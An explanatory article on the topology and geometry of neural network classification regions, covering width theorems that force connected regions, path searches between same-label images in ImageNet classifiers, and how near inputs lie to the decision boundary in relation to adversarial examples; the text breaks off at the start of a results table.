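# Connected classification regions and the distance to the decision boundary in neural networks

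## Regions, boundaries and the smallest change that flips a label

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. It therefore divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each label. How far one can rely on a neural network depends partly on whether each region is a single connected piece and how far inputs lie from the boundary of their region. For networks that recognise images, the evidence suggests that the regions are large and connected, and that ordinary photographs lie so close to a boundary that a change too faint to see can move them across it, changing their label.

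### Classifiers and their regions

A classifier takes an image as a list of d numbers, which is a point in d-dimensional space. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) uses handwritten digits of 28 by 28 grey pixels, which have 784 coordinates, and colour photographs of 221 by 221 pixels, which have 146,523. In a neural network, such a point passes through successive layers of units. As Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the larger of zero and its input. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space splits into polyhedra, called linear pieces, and on each piece the network equals a single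 affine function (a linear function plus a constant). Linear pieces differ from the classifier's regions, since one region can span many pieces and its edge can run through the middle of one.

The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the label is the class with the highest logit. Networks often turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which keeps their order and so doesn't change the label.

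Let fᵢ(x) be the logit of class i at the input x. The classification region of class i is the set of inputs that the classifier labels i. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) defines the pairwise decision boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs where F(x) = fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) = 0. This is typically a curve when the input has two coordinates, and a surface of dimension d − 1 when it has d. Where a third class has a higher logit than both i and j, a tie between i and j does not affect the label. The classifier's decision boundary is therefore the set of inputs where the two highest logits tie.

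Authors also differ on what counts as an input. Fawzi and colleagues let the regions cover all of d-dimensional space, including points with pixel values that no image file could hold, while Tabacof and Valle keep every input inside the permitted pixel range. The choice matters because a path that joins two images without changing the label may need to leave the permitted range, and restricting inputs to that range can lengthen the shortest route to the boundary but never shorten it.

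### Pieces and holes

A region is connected if any two of its points have a continuous path between them that stays inside the region. The mainland of a country is connected in this sense, because a walker can get from any town to any other without crossing a frontier or the sea. Add one offshore island and the country has two connected components, the separate pieces of a region that is not connected. (Topologists also use a weaker definition of connectedness, in terms of open sets. The two agree for the set of inputs where one logit of a continuous network strictly exceeds all the others.)

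A connected region is simply connected if every closed loop inside it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. Mainland South Africa is connected but not simply connected, because it surrounds Lesotho. A rope laid around Lesotho on South African soil cannot tighten to a point without crossing the border. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, interpret this property for images. Two different routes between the same pair of images form a loop, and if a continuous surface inside the region fills that loop, one route can slide into the other while every image on the way keeps its label. In three or more dimensions, a region with a hole can still be simply connected. A solid ball with a bubble at its centre is one example, since a loop can slip round the side of the bubble.

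### The minimal perturbation

A perturbation is a vector r added to an input, and a norm measures its size. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any coordinate, and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. For r = (3, −4) these are 5, 4 and 7. The l0 "norm" counts the coordinates that change, here 2. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling r does not double the count. A perturbation with a small l-infinity norm can change every pixel of an image slightly, while one with a small l0 norm changes only a few pixels but can change them by any amount.

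The minimal perturbation r(x) is the smallest r, in a chosen norm, for which x + r has a different label from x. Its norm is the boundary distance of x. Strictly, the point at exactly this distance is a tie between labels, and the label flips just beyond it, so Zhao (2026), in the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the distance as an infimum rather than a minimum and calls it the local robust radius. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, call the same quantity in l2 the robustness of the classifier at x.

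An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show a photograph that a network labels "whale" and a nearly identical one that it labels "turtle". The alteration need not be the smallest one that works, as long as it stays within the allowed size. The boundary distance also depends on the label the classifier originally gave, whereas an adversarial example is wrong relative to the true label, so even a misclassified image has a boundary distance.

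In l2, the minimal perturbation r from x to a smooth boundary is perpendicular to the boundary at x + r. Otherwise, moving x + r along the boundary in some direction would shorten r. In symbols, minimising ‖r‖² subject to F(x + r) = 0 requires r to be a multiple of the gradient of F at x + r, and that gradient is perpendicular to the boundary F = 0.

The minimal perturbation is guaranteed to be perpendicular to the decision boundary only if the boundary is smooth at the point closest to x and distance is measured in the l2 norm. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat facets, and if the closest point lies on a crease between them, there is no single tangent plane to be perpendicular to. In the l-infinity norm, the points within a given distance of x form a cube. As this cube grows, it usually first touches a flat boundary at a corner, so the minimal perturbation points along a diagonal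 of the cube, however the boundary is tilted.

### The distance to a linear boundary

For one kind of classifier the boundary distance has an exact formula. Take two classes and a score w·x + b whose sign decides the label, and suppose the score at x is s > 0. A perturbation r changes the score by exactly w·r, so it reaches the boundary when w·r = −s. How short can such an r be? The answer depends on the dual norm of w, which is the largest value that w·r can take when r has norm 1, or in other words the most that one unit of perturbation can move the score. It follows that |w·r| is at most the dual norm of w times the norm of r. Any r that reaches the boundary therefore has norm at least s divided by the dual norm of w, and an r in the most effective direction attains this bound. Hence

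distance from x to the boundary = |w·x + b| / (dual norm of w).

As *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) notes, l2 is its own dual, and l1 and l-infinity are dual to each other. A perturbation with l-infinity norm 1 can move every coordinate by 1, so it can change the score by up to the sum of the absolute weights, which is the l1 norm of w. A perturbation with l1 norm 1 changes the score most when all of it goes to the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, so the maximum change is the l-infinity norm of w.

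The distance to the boundary can depend heavily on the norm, especially when the input has many coordinates. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that if w has n entries of average size m, an l-infinity change of ε can move the score by εmn, which grows with n although no single coordinate changes by more than ε. Suppose w has 10,000 entries of size 0.01 each. Its l2 norm is 1 and its l1 norm is 100, so an input with a score of 1 lies at distance 1 from the boundary in l2 and 0.01 in l-infinity.

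With more than two classes and affine logits, each rival class k has its own flat boundary, where fₖ equals the leading logit. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the region around x as a convex polyhedron whose faces lie on these boundaries, and the shortest way out is through the nearest face. The distance to that face is the smallest value, over all rivals, of the logit gap at x divided by the dual norm of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors.

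The rival with the smallest gap need not be the nearest. Let x = (2, 0), with logits

- f₁ = 2x₁ + x₂
- f₂ = 1.5x₁ + x₂
- f₃ = −x₁ − 3x₂ + 4

At x these equal 4, 3 and 2, so the label is class 1 and the runner-up is class 2.

| Rival | Logit gap | Weight difference | l2 distance | l-infinity distance | l1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 2 | 1 | (0.5, 0) | 1 / 0.5 = 2 | 1 / 0.5 = 2 | 1 / 0.5 = 2 |
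| Class 3 | 2 | (3, 4) | 2 / 5 = 0.4 | 2 / 7 ≈ 0.29 | 2 / 4 = 0.5 |

The logit of class 3 trails f₁ by twice as much as that of class 2, but its boundary with class 1 is only one fifth as far away in l2 distance. Because f₁ and f₂ have almost the same weights, they rise and fall together, and the input must move far before f₂ catches up. The logit f₃ slopes the other way. The minimal l2 perturbation is (−0.24, −0.32), which moves the input from (2, 0) to (1.76, −0.32), where f₁ and f₃ both equal 3.2. The minimal l-infinity perturbation lowers both coordinates by about 0.29, and the minimal l1 perturbation lowers only the second, by 0.5. The nearest point with f₁ = f₂ is the origin, where class 3 already leads by 4 to 0, so crossing the boundary between classes 1 and 2 there does not change the label.

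A small gap between the logits therefore doesn't reliably mean that the decision boundary is close. In a deep network, the effective weights vary with the input, so the formula applies only to a local affine approximation. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, define local robustness this way, using the affine function that matches the network at x. For a ReLU network, the result is exact if the whole ball of that radius around x fits inside one linear piece. Otherwise, the boundary may be nearer or farther than the estimate.

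### Why one property does not settle the other

Connectedness and distance to the boundary are logically independent. A corridor in the plane that is a thousand units long and 0.02 wide is connected, but no point in it is more than 0.01 from the edge. Two separate discs of radius 10 form a disconnected region whose centres each lie 10 units from the edge. Shrinking the whole input space by a factor of a thousand also shrinks every distance by that factor, but leaves the number of connected pieces unchanged.

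A simply shaped region doesn't guarantee that inputs lie far from the decision boundary, as linear classifiers show. With two classes, each region is a half-space, which is convex (it contains the straight segment between any two of its points) and therefore connected and simply connected. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate was 1.6%. When they shifted each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that favored the wrong label, the error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read digits altered by that much.

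Connectedness and boundary distance are linked in one weak way. The open ball around an input, with radius equal to the input's distance from the boundary, lies inside the input's region. If the balls around two inputs with the same label overlap, the inputs belong to the same connected component. But images very near the boundary have tiny balls, and two different photographs of a whale are much too far apart for theirs to overlap. Measuring boundary distance therefore cannot show whether those photographs share a component.

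### From isolated pockets to connected regions

Research on adversarial examples brought the two questions together. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that deep networks misclassify images after tiny, deliberately chosen changes, and they framed the search for such images as minimising the size of the change. They guessed that the misclassified images lie in pockets of very low probability, scattered through the input space much as the rational numbers are among the reals, so that random sampling almost never hits one even though there is one close to nearly every image. This was in effect a guess about connectedness, because an isolated pocket of "turtle" that contains an altered whale image is a separate component of the turtle region. Four years later, Fawzi and colleagues studied both questions together, asking whether each label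 has one large connected region or many small ones and examining how the boundary curves at the point where the minimal perturbation meets it.

Two earlier experiments count against the idea that adversarial images are isolated points. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image along one adversarial direction and found wrong labels over long unbroken stretches, "not in fine pockets". Tabacof and Valle reasoned that isolated points that only a guided search can reach would be much less worrying than large areas. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers and added random noise to every image, a hundred times at each strength. To escape the wrong label completely, the noise had to be considerably stronger than the distortion that had produced the adversarial image, although labels were even more stable around the original images. Neither experiment shows that the regions are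 connected, because a large region can still be cut off from the rest of its class.

Fawzi and colleagues judged the connectivity of a trained network's classification regions too complex to settle by theory, so they tested it by search. They looked for paths between images with the same label, including adversarial images, that stayed within that label's region, and found one for every pair they tried. When Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) published the work again as *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, they wrote that this finding went against a common belief that classification regions are disconnected and concentrate around the data points.

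## Network widths that force regions to be connected

For one family of networks, Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018) proved in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* that each classification region is connected if the layers are narrow enough, whatever weights training produces. This result covers every pair of images in a region, whereas a search for paths covers only the pairs it tries.

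### The conditions

The width of a layer is the number of units in it, and the hidden layers are those between the input and the logits. Let the input have d coordinates, and let the hidden layers have widths n₁, n₂ and so on. The theorem requires that

- the widths never exceed the input dimension and never increase from one layer to the next, so that d ≥ n₁ ≥ n₂ ≥ …, a shape that Nguyen and colleagues call pyramidal;
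- the weight matrix of every hidden layer has full rank, which in such a network means that the weighted sums in a layer can take any combination of values;
- the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, is continuous and strictly increasing and takes every real value.

Leaky ReLU meets the last condition. It outputs t when t is positive and αt when t is negative, where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Ordinary ReLU fails the condition because it is flat below zero and never negative. The sigmoid function also fails because, although it is strictly increasing, its values stay between 0 and 1. The theorem sets no limit on the depth of the network or the number of classes, and it covers convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image. Under the theorem's conditions, every region is an open, connected subset of d-dimensional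 space.

### Working back from the logits

The proof starts with the output vector y of the last hidden layer. Let V be the set of y for which class j has the largest logit. The logits are affine functions of y, so V is an intersection of open half-spaces, one for each other class. V is therefore convex and connected.

A layer turns m numbers x into n numbers by computing z = Wᵀx + b and applying the activation function σ to each entry of z. Because σ is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value, it has a continuous inverse defined on all real numbers. Applying this inverse to each entry turns any path in V into a path of z values, so the set of z that σ maps into V is connected.

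The affine step needs more care, because many inputs x can give the same z. Since W has full rank and n ≤ m, every z has at least one x behind it, and all the solutions are

x = W(WᵀW)⁻¹(z − b) + u, where Wᵀu = 0.

The first term is one particular solution, which varies continuously with z. The vectors u form the kernel of Wᵀ, a subspace of dimension m − n. We can join two solutions by moving z along a path inside its connected set while moving u in a straight line from its first value to its second. Every point on the way solves the equation for some permitted z. The set of x that lead into V is therefore connected, and it is open because the layer is continuous. The same argument then applies to this set at the previous layer, and repeating it back to the input shows that the region of class j is open and connected.

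The argument also proves that each region is simply connected, which the theorem does not state. Taking the preimage under σ bends a set without tearing it, and taking the preimage under the affine map only extends the set along m − n straight directions. Neither step can create a hole, and V has none.

### Where the guarantee ends

The theorem can fail when a layer has just one more unit than the input dimension. For example, with a single input x, two leaky ReLU units can compute σ(x) and σ(−x), which sum to (1 − α)|x|. If this sum is one class's logit and the other class has a constant positive logit c, the network predicts the first class wherever |x| exceeds c/(1 − α), which is two separate half-lines. The proof fails at the affine step because a layer wider than its input can only produce values of z in a lower-dimensional affine subspace, and a connected set can intersect that subspace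 in several separate pieces.

Nguyen and colleagues saw the same threshold in trained networks. They generated points in a square, with one of two classes in separate patches, and fitted networks with a single hidden layer of leaky ReLUs. With two hidden units the boundary was essentially a straight line, and with three the regions were disconnected. Makhoul, El-Jaroudi and Schwartz (1991) had already shown in *Partitioning capabilities of two-layer neural networks* that one hidden layer can produce disconnected regions in older networks, whose units output one of two values according to a threshold. Earlier observers had reported only connected regions. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the first layer of those networks also needs d + 1 units to produce disconnected regions.

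The widths must also never increase, even when all of them stay within d. The paper gives a counterexample with two inputs, a hidden layer with one unit and then a hidden layer with two, all leaky ReLUs with α = 0.5. The single unit passes on only x₁ + x₂, so the rest of the network is a one-input network with a two-unit layer. The network predicts the first class where x₁ + x₂ is above 2 or below −4, so that class's region is disconnected. The paper's abstract gives the condition as "no layer has more hidden units than the input dimension", which omits the requirement that widths never increase.

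A weight matrix without full rank can also produce disconnected regions, by discarding part of the input before a later step folds what remains. In the paper's example, both hidden units ignore x₂, and the network predicts one class wherever |x₁| > 1, a region with two separate parts. Nguyen and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice, because the set of rank-deficient matrices has measure zero and the noise in training pushes the weights away from it. When they trained a network on data with this layout, the matrix had full rank and the regions were connected.

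### Why ordinary ReLU escapes

Ordinary ReLU needs a counterexample of its own. Nguyen and colleagues built a ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units and two classes, in which the widths and ranks all satisfy the theorem. Its first hidden layer outputs y₁ = max(x₁, 0) and y₂ = max(x₂, 0). Working through the remaining weights, the lead of class 1 over class 2, multiplied by √2, comes to

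1 − y₁ − y₂ + 3·max(0, y₂ − y₁ − 3).

If y₂ is at most y₁ + 3, the last term is zero and the network predicts class 1 when y₁ + y₂ < 1. In terms of the inputs, this is the set where x₁ < 1, x₂ < 1 and x₁ + x₂ < 1. If y₂ is larger than y₁ + 3, the expression becomes 2y₂ − 4y₁ − 8, which is positive when y₂ > 2y₁ + 4. This gives a second class 1 set, where x₂ > 4 and 2x₁ − x₂ + 4 < 0. The two sets are separated by the strip where x₂ is between 1 and 4, which belongs to class 2. On the line x₁ = 0, for example, the expression equals 1 at x₂ = 0, −1 at x₂ = 2 and 2 at x₂ = 5.

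In the full plane of y₁ and y₂, the expression is positive on a connected set with two arms that join where y₁ is below −1. But ReLU outputs are never negative, so the network can only produce points in the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are at least zero. That quarter contains the two arms but not the part where they join.

Replacing every ReLU in this network with a leaky ReLU with α = 0.01 makes the theorem apply again, so the region of class 1 becomes connected. Any path in this region from (0, 0) to (0, 5) must cross the line y₂ = y₁ + 3, and on that line the network still predicts class 1 only where y₁ < −1. With α = 0.01, this means x₁ < −100, so the path that the theorem guarantees can require a very long detour.

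### Narrow networks have no islands

Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, proved a weaker property for networks with ReLU or any continuous, strictly monotonic activation function. If no layer is wider than the input, every connected component of every region is unbounded. The result needs no condition on rank, and the widths may rise and fall from layer to layer. Because the output layer counts as a layer, there can be no more classes than input coordinates.

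The reason is that enclosing a point in d dimensions takes at least d + 1 flat walls, as with the three sides of a triangle in the plane. With at most d classes, each class borders at most d − 1 others, so its set V in the last hidden layer has too few walls to be bounded. When the layers are invertible, a bounded component in the input space would map to a bounded piece of V with an edge in V's interior. Points just beyond that edge would have the same label, so the component would extend further than supposed. Beise and colleagues handle singular weight matrices by approximating them with invertible ones. For ReLU, they use the fact that once a unit outputs zero, its weighted sum can fall indefinitely without affecting the label.

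Such a network therefore cannot have the bounded pockets that Szegedy and colleagues' early guess about adversarial images might suggest. Its decision regions can still have several unbounded pieces, as in the two-layer ReLU example.

Unbounded regions, however, extend beyond the range of valid pixel values. Beise and colleagues give a small ReLU network on the square [−1, 1]² in which one class occupies two corners that connect only outside the square, and they note that a leaky ReLU version is easy to construct. A region can therefore split into several pieces when inputs are restricted to valid images, even where the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues applies.

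Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On Transversality of Bent Hyperplane Arrangements and the Topological Expressiveness*, proved the result again for ReLU networks with two classes and at least two inputs, and found that the decision boundary is also either empty or unbounded. They also found that with a single hidden layer of d + 1 units, one more than the limit, a region can have a bounded component, but typically no more than one. Two later papers reach related limits by different methods. *Dimensionality reduction and width of deep neural networks* (2025) uses topological degree, a signed count of how often a map covers its target, and recommends a width above the input dimension for data whose classes are linked like the rings of a chain. *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* (2026) treats residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input. When such a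 network stays close to a function whose gradient never vanishes, its decision boundary must reach the edge of the input domain and cannot close around one class.

To test how much these limits matter for data, Beise and colleagues first trained ReLU networks to separate a sphere from a larger one around it, a task that requires a bounded region, in 2, 3, 8 and 20 dimensions. Over 100 training runs for each setting, no network of width d reached 100% test accuracy, while some of width d + 1 did. On three standard sets of small images, two of handwritten characters and one of clothing, networks far narrower than the input classified every training image correctly. This is not so surprising, because in two or more dimensions connected regions can always pass between finitely many points. For the same reason, perfect training accuracy doesn't show whether the true classes are connected.

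### The search for an exact condition

Le and Phung (2019) claim in *When Can Neural Networks Learn Connected Decision Regions?* that, for networks with continuous one-to-one activation functions, the region of class j is connected if and only if the set of logit vectors the network can produce with class j leading is connected. A connected region does imply a connected set of logit vectors, because a continuous function maps connected sets to connected sets. The converse fails for wide networks. In the one-input example above, x and −x have the same logits, so the logit vectors in which the class leads form a single half-line, although its region has two pieces. The proof infers that a set is connected because its image under an affine map is connected, which is invalid when the map sends separate pieces to the same connected set.

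Le and Phung add sufficient conditions for pyramidal networks to have connected regions. A single hidden layer of at most d ReLUs with full-rank weights is always enough. Nguyen and colleagues had proved the same for any continuous, strictly increasing activation, such as the sigmoid, because the outputs of such a layer fill a box, whose intersection with the convex set V is also convex. Deeper ReLU networks have connected regions if each weight matrix has full rank and contains a square block whose inverse has no negative entries, and the biases satisfy a matching sign condition. The ReLU counterexample violates the condition on the inverse because its second weight matrix is a rotation whose inverse has a negative entry.

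For deeper networks with activations such as softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, the requirement is much stricter because the matrix itself must also be non-negative from the second layer on. Le and Phung note that a non-negative square block with a non-negative inverse can only permute and rescale its inputs. If all the layers have the same width, every unit after the first layer would therefore have to take input from just one unit in the previous layer, and nothing in ordinary training favors this structure.

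### What this says about image classifiers

Fawzi and colleagues found same-label paths in CaffeNet, a convolutional network for photographs. It takes colour images of 227 by 227 pixels, so its input dimension is 154,587. For limits of this kind, the width of a convolutional layer is the number of channels times the height times the width of its output, as *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) points out. CaffeNet's first layer applies 96 filters at 55 by 55 positions, which gives it 290,400 units, nearly twice the input dimension. The network also uses ordinary ReLU. Therefore, neither the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues nor the result on unbounded components applies to it.

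Other network designs also have layers wider than their input. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, while a first layer that applies 64 filters at every pixel has 65,536 units. *Topological properties of basins of attraction* (2020) gives an alternative proof of the theorem and presents the theorem as an explanation of the path experiments for pyramidal networks. CaffeNet, the network in which the paths were found, is not pyramidal, so the explanation does not apply to it. Swaminathan and Akgün likewise observe that the width results do not establish simple connectedness for the image classifiers they test.

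A wide layer allows disconnected regions but does not guarantee them. If CaffeNet's regions are connected, the cause must be something other than its layer widths, perhaps the data or the kind of function that training tends to find.

### Forced connections and adversarial examples

Nguyen and colleagues think the best possible classifier is unlikely to have connected regions, so they treat their theorem as a warning about narrow networks. If the inputs that truly belong to a class form separate clusters, a narrow network may fit all the training data, but its region for that class must still contain a path between the clusters. Some inputs along this path don't belong to the class, and an attacker could exploit the network's mistakes on them.

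To illustrate this, they took one image of a handwritten 1 and rotated it. Rotations between −5° and 5° formed the red class. The blue class had two parts, from −20° to −15° and from 15° to 20°. Each class had 2,000 training images. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 784 leaky ReLUs, one per pixel, and it made no training errors. The weights had full rank, so the blue region had to be connected. They then perturbed a red image slightly until the network classified it as blue, and joined it by straight segments to one blue image from each part. At 10,000 evenly spaced points on each segment, the network classified the images as blue with high confidence, including some that look like red ones. In a ten-class network with 200 hidden units, a similar path joined two different handwritten 5s through an adversarial image of a 4.

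These paths show a narrow network behaving as the theorem requires, but they don't show that narrowness produced the adversarial images. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test a wider network for comparison, and their method, which uses one attack and two straight segments, could work at any width. Fawzi and colleagues found paths to adversarial images in CaffeNet, where nothing forces the regions to be connected.

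The theorem also does not determine where the connecting path runs. The rotated digits trace a curve through a space of 784 dimensions, and a path between the two blue ends can leave the curve and pass far from every red image, just as the path in the leaky ReLU example had to go beyond x₁ = −100. The theorem does not imply that the blue region comes within a small perturbation of a red image. That is a separate fact about boundary distance, which the attack established. Nguyen and colleagues address the related objection that digits do not fill the whole image space. They answer that one could add a background class for everything else, which would make the ability to form disconnected regions even more important. With such a class, the connecting path would certainly contain misclassified inputs, though they might look like noise rather than another digit.

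Their practical advice is to include a layer wider than the input, preferably the first, and not to assume that a simple classifier is safe. The second point is consistent with the failure of the linear classifier on 3s and 7s. But extra width has not worked well as a defence, since the convolutional networks that label photographs usually have it already, and small perturbations still change their labels.

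## Searching for paths between images with the same label

No theorem about network width applies to CaffeNet, so the evidence that its classification regions are connected has to come from searching for paths that join pairs of images without changing label.

### The algorithm

The paths that Fawzi and colleagues look for consist of straight segments joined at corners, which they call anchor points. Given two inputs x₁ and x₂ with the same label, the algorithm has four steps:

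1. Take the midpoint m = (x₁ + x₂)/2.
2. If the network gives m a different label, add to m the smallest l2 perturbation that restores the label of x₁ and x₂.
3. Check the label at closely spaced points along the segments from x₁ to m and from m to x₂. If it never changes, the path is complete.
4. Otherwise, apply the same steps to the pair x₁, m and to the pair m, x₂, and join the two resulting paths.

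If the midpoint already has the right label, step 2 leaves it where it is, and step 3 checks the straight line from x₁ to x₂. The algorithm therefore accepts a straight line whenever one works.

Step 2 is the minimal perturbation problem, except that the target label is fixed in advance. For a deep network, one can usually only approximate the solution, but this doesn't weaken the result because any point with the right label can serve as a corner.

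Neighbouring points checked in step 3 are 10,000 times closer together than the two original images. If the original images differ by 50 grey levels out of 255 in a typical pixel, neighbouring points differ by 0.005 of a level, which is far too small for an ordinary image file to store.

The search can also fail if x₁ and x₂ lie in different components of the region. Every corner has the right label and so belongs to some component. At every stage, then, at least one segment runs from one component to another, and the label must change somewhere along it. If the gap between the components is wider than the sampling step, a sample will land in it, and the algorithm will keep splitting segments forever. A narrower gap could fall between two samples and go undetected.

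### Three thousand pairs

Fawzi and colleagues ran the search on CaffeNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. They took the photographs from the validation set, which is kept out of training, and tested 1,000 pairs in each of three scenarios:

- two photographs to which the network gives the same label;
- a photograph and an adversarial image, made by perturbing a photograph with some other label until the network gives it the label of the first;
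- a photograph and perturbed noise, made in the same way from a random point on a sphere whose radius is the typical norm of an image.

In all three, "the same label" means the label the network gives, whether or not it is correct. One of the paper's illustrations includes an adversarial image and a noise image, both of which the network labels "puma", as it does a real puma.

The search found a path for every pair. The paths had 10 anchor points on average, and their average length was 1.0001 times the straight-line distance between the ends. GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, three deeper convolutional networks, gave similar results.

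The length ratio understates how far a path can deviate from the straight line. If the ends are a distance L apart and the path has length 1.0001L, every point on it lies inside an ellipsoid with the two ends as foci. The ellipsoid's half-width is (L/2)√(1.0001² − 1), or about 0.007L, so the path can deviate from the straight line by up to 0.7% of the distance between the images. Such small deviations can change which regions the path crosses. In one example, the straight line between two photographs crosses four other regions, and the bent path avoids them all.

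These short detours suggest one way that classification regions can be connected even though decision boundaries are nearby. Where the straight line leaves the region, a small perturbation is enough to return to it. Step 2 is effectively a targeted adversarial attack on the midpoint, and it succeeds with a small change for the same reason that attacks on photographs do.

Fawzi and colleagues note that their sampling is not a formal certificate, because the boundary could curve between neighbouring samples. They still consider the check conservative, especially for networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that they expect to limit how sharply the boundary bends. They wrote in the 2017 version that a path "always exists", but weakened this in the 2018 version to say only that the evidence "hints" at it.

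For a network that is exactly piecewise linear, checking the label at every breakpoint along a straight segment could in principle close this gap. The logits along the segment are piecewise linear functions of one variable. Between two neighbouring breakpoints every logit is affine, so a class that has the highest logit at both breakpoints also has the highest logit everywhere between them. These checks would therefore prove that the label holds along the whole segment, although a large network can have very many breakpoints.

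Searches on other networks have had the same outcome. Gu and Borovykh (2023), in *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, found straight or bent paths between inputs of the same class in every case they studied. They searched both the input space and latent space, which contains a network's internal representations of its inputs. Swaminathan and Akgün applied the construction of Fawzi and colleagues to six newer ImageNet classifiers, including two transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. As the first step in a test for holes, they joined four images into a loop of four paths for each classifier and each of the 1,000 labels, for a total of 24,000 paths.

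A mixture of two valid images is a valid image, since each pixel value lies between the corresponding values in the originals. However, the correction in step 2 can push some pixels outside the permitted range. The paths are therefore evidence about regions in the full input space, not regions restricted to valid images.

### From pairs to regions

If the label holds all along a path, the path proves that its two ends lie in the same component. It proves nothing about any other pair, except where paths share an end and so join into longer ones. With 1,000 pairs and 1,000 labels, each scenario tested about one pair per region on average, so the experiment examined many regions but none thoroughly.

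The results do limit how common separate pieces can be among inputs of the kinds tested. Suppose each label's region had a separate piece containing a share q of the photographs with that label. Two random photographs with the same label would then lie in different pieces with probability 2q(1 − q). A thousand successful searches in a row imply, at 95% confidence, that this probability is below about 0.3%, so q is below about 0.15%.

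This is a limit on the share of photographs, not on the number or volume of the pieces. A region could have any number of pieces that contain almost no photographs, and random sampling would almost never start a search in one. Szegedy and colleagues imagined pockets of this kind. The second scenario is the most informative of the three because it uses an attack to reach places that random sampling misses, but it covers only the adversarial images that the chosen attack produces. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that deep networks create "single large regions containing all points of the same label", but 3,000 pairs are not enough to establish this.

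A failed search would not have proved that a region is disconnected. In the small leaky ReLU network of the previous section, the region of class 1 is connected, but the path from (0, 0) to (0, 5) has to go beyond x₁ = −100. The algorithm would take the midpoint (0, 2.5), move it to the nearest edge of the region, at x₂ of about 1 or 4, and then keep splitting a segment that crosses the same gap. The algorithm can find paths that run close to the straight line, so its success on every pair is evidence that image classifiers have such paths, which is a stronger property than connectedness.

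### Nearly straight, but not convex

If an almost straight path can always join two images with the same label, the regions might be convex. Fawzi and colleagues tested this with random mixtures, which are weighted averages of k images with non-negative weights that sum to 1. In a convex region, every mixture of images with the same label keeps that label, for any k.

The images came from the validation set, and the networks were a ResNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-19. A random mixture of two images kept the label about 80% of the time. The share fell steeply as the number of images grew, and mixtures of five or more usually had a different label. The regions are therefore not convex. The 80% figure refers to single points on the line between two images. The share of lines that lie entirely inside the region may be lower, because a line leaves the region if any part of it has a different label.

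Mixtures of two images can stay in the region even when mixtures of more images leave it. Suppose the region is the surface of a hollow pyramid with four triangular faces. A mixture of two corners lies on an edge and a mixture of three lies on a face, so both are in the region, but a mixture of all four lies in the empty interior. This surface is simply connected, so a region can fail the test even if no loop in it gets caught on a hole. For photographs, one plausible reason for the decline is that averaging many of them gives a blurred image unlike anything the network saw in training.

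### Paths that keep the network confident

A path can keep the same label throughout while the network loses nearly all confidence in that label. With 1,000 classes, a class can rank first with a softmax probability barely above 0.1% if the others share the rest evenly. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) looked for paths that meet a stricter condition. They required the cross-entropy loss to stay below 0.001. This loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the chosen class, so that probability had to stay above 99.9%.

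Vrabel and colleagues took the idea from research on network weights, where paths of low loss often join the different solutions from separate training runs. This property is known as mode connectivity. They kept the weights fixed and varied the image instead.

In the basic experiment, A and C are two photographs of the same class on which GoogLeNet has a loss of about 0.0001 or less. Vrabel and colleagues mixed them in 1,000 proportions and found the mixture B with the highest loss, which is the top of the loss barrier between A and C. They then lowered B's loss with 1,024 steps of gradient descent. B could move only at right angles to the line AC, because otherwise it could reach a low loss by moving back towards A or C. Penalties kept the result, B′, close to B and discouraged fine-grained patterns.

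B′ looks almost identical to B, since the largest change to any pixel is 1 to 5% of the image's largest pixel value. The new path runs straight from A to B′ and then straight from B′ to C. If a secondary barrier remains on either segment, the same procedure can be repeated on that segment. The method resembles that of Fawzi and colleagues, but it corrects the worst point on the line rather than the midpoint.

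Paths from adversarial images took longer to find. Vrabel and colleagues altered a photograph of a revolver until GoogLeNet labelled it "golf ball" and then looked for a path to a photograph of a real golf ball. After one correction, both halves of the path still had barriers well above the limit, and removing them took further rounds of correction.

To check whether this difference is general, they measured the barriers on straight lines between many more pairs of images. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they took seven pairs of photographs and dropped the two pairs whose ends differed most in loss, which left 5,000 pairs. They built another 5,000 in the same way, pairing a photograph of the class with an adversarial image targeted at that class. The table gives the highest loss on the line and how far it exceeds the loss at the higher-loss end.

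| Pairs | Peak loss, mean | Peak loss, median | Gap, mean | Gap, median |
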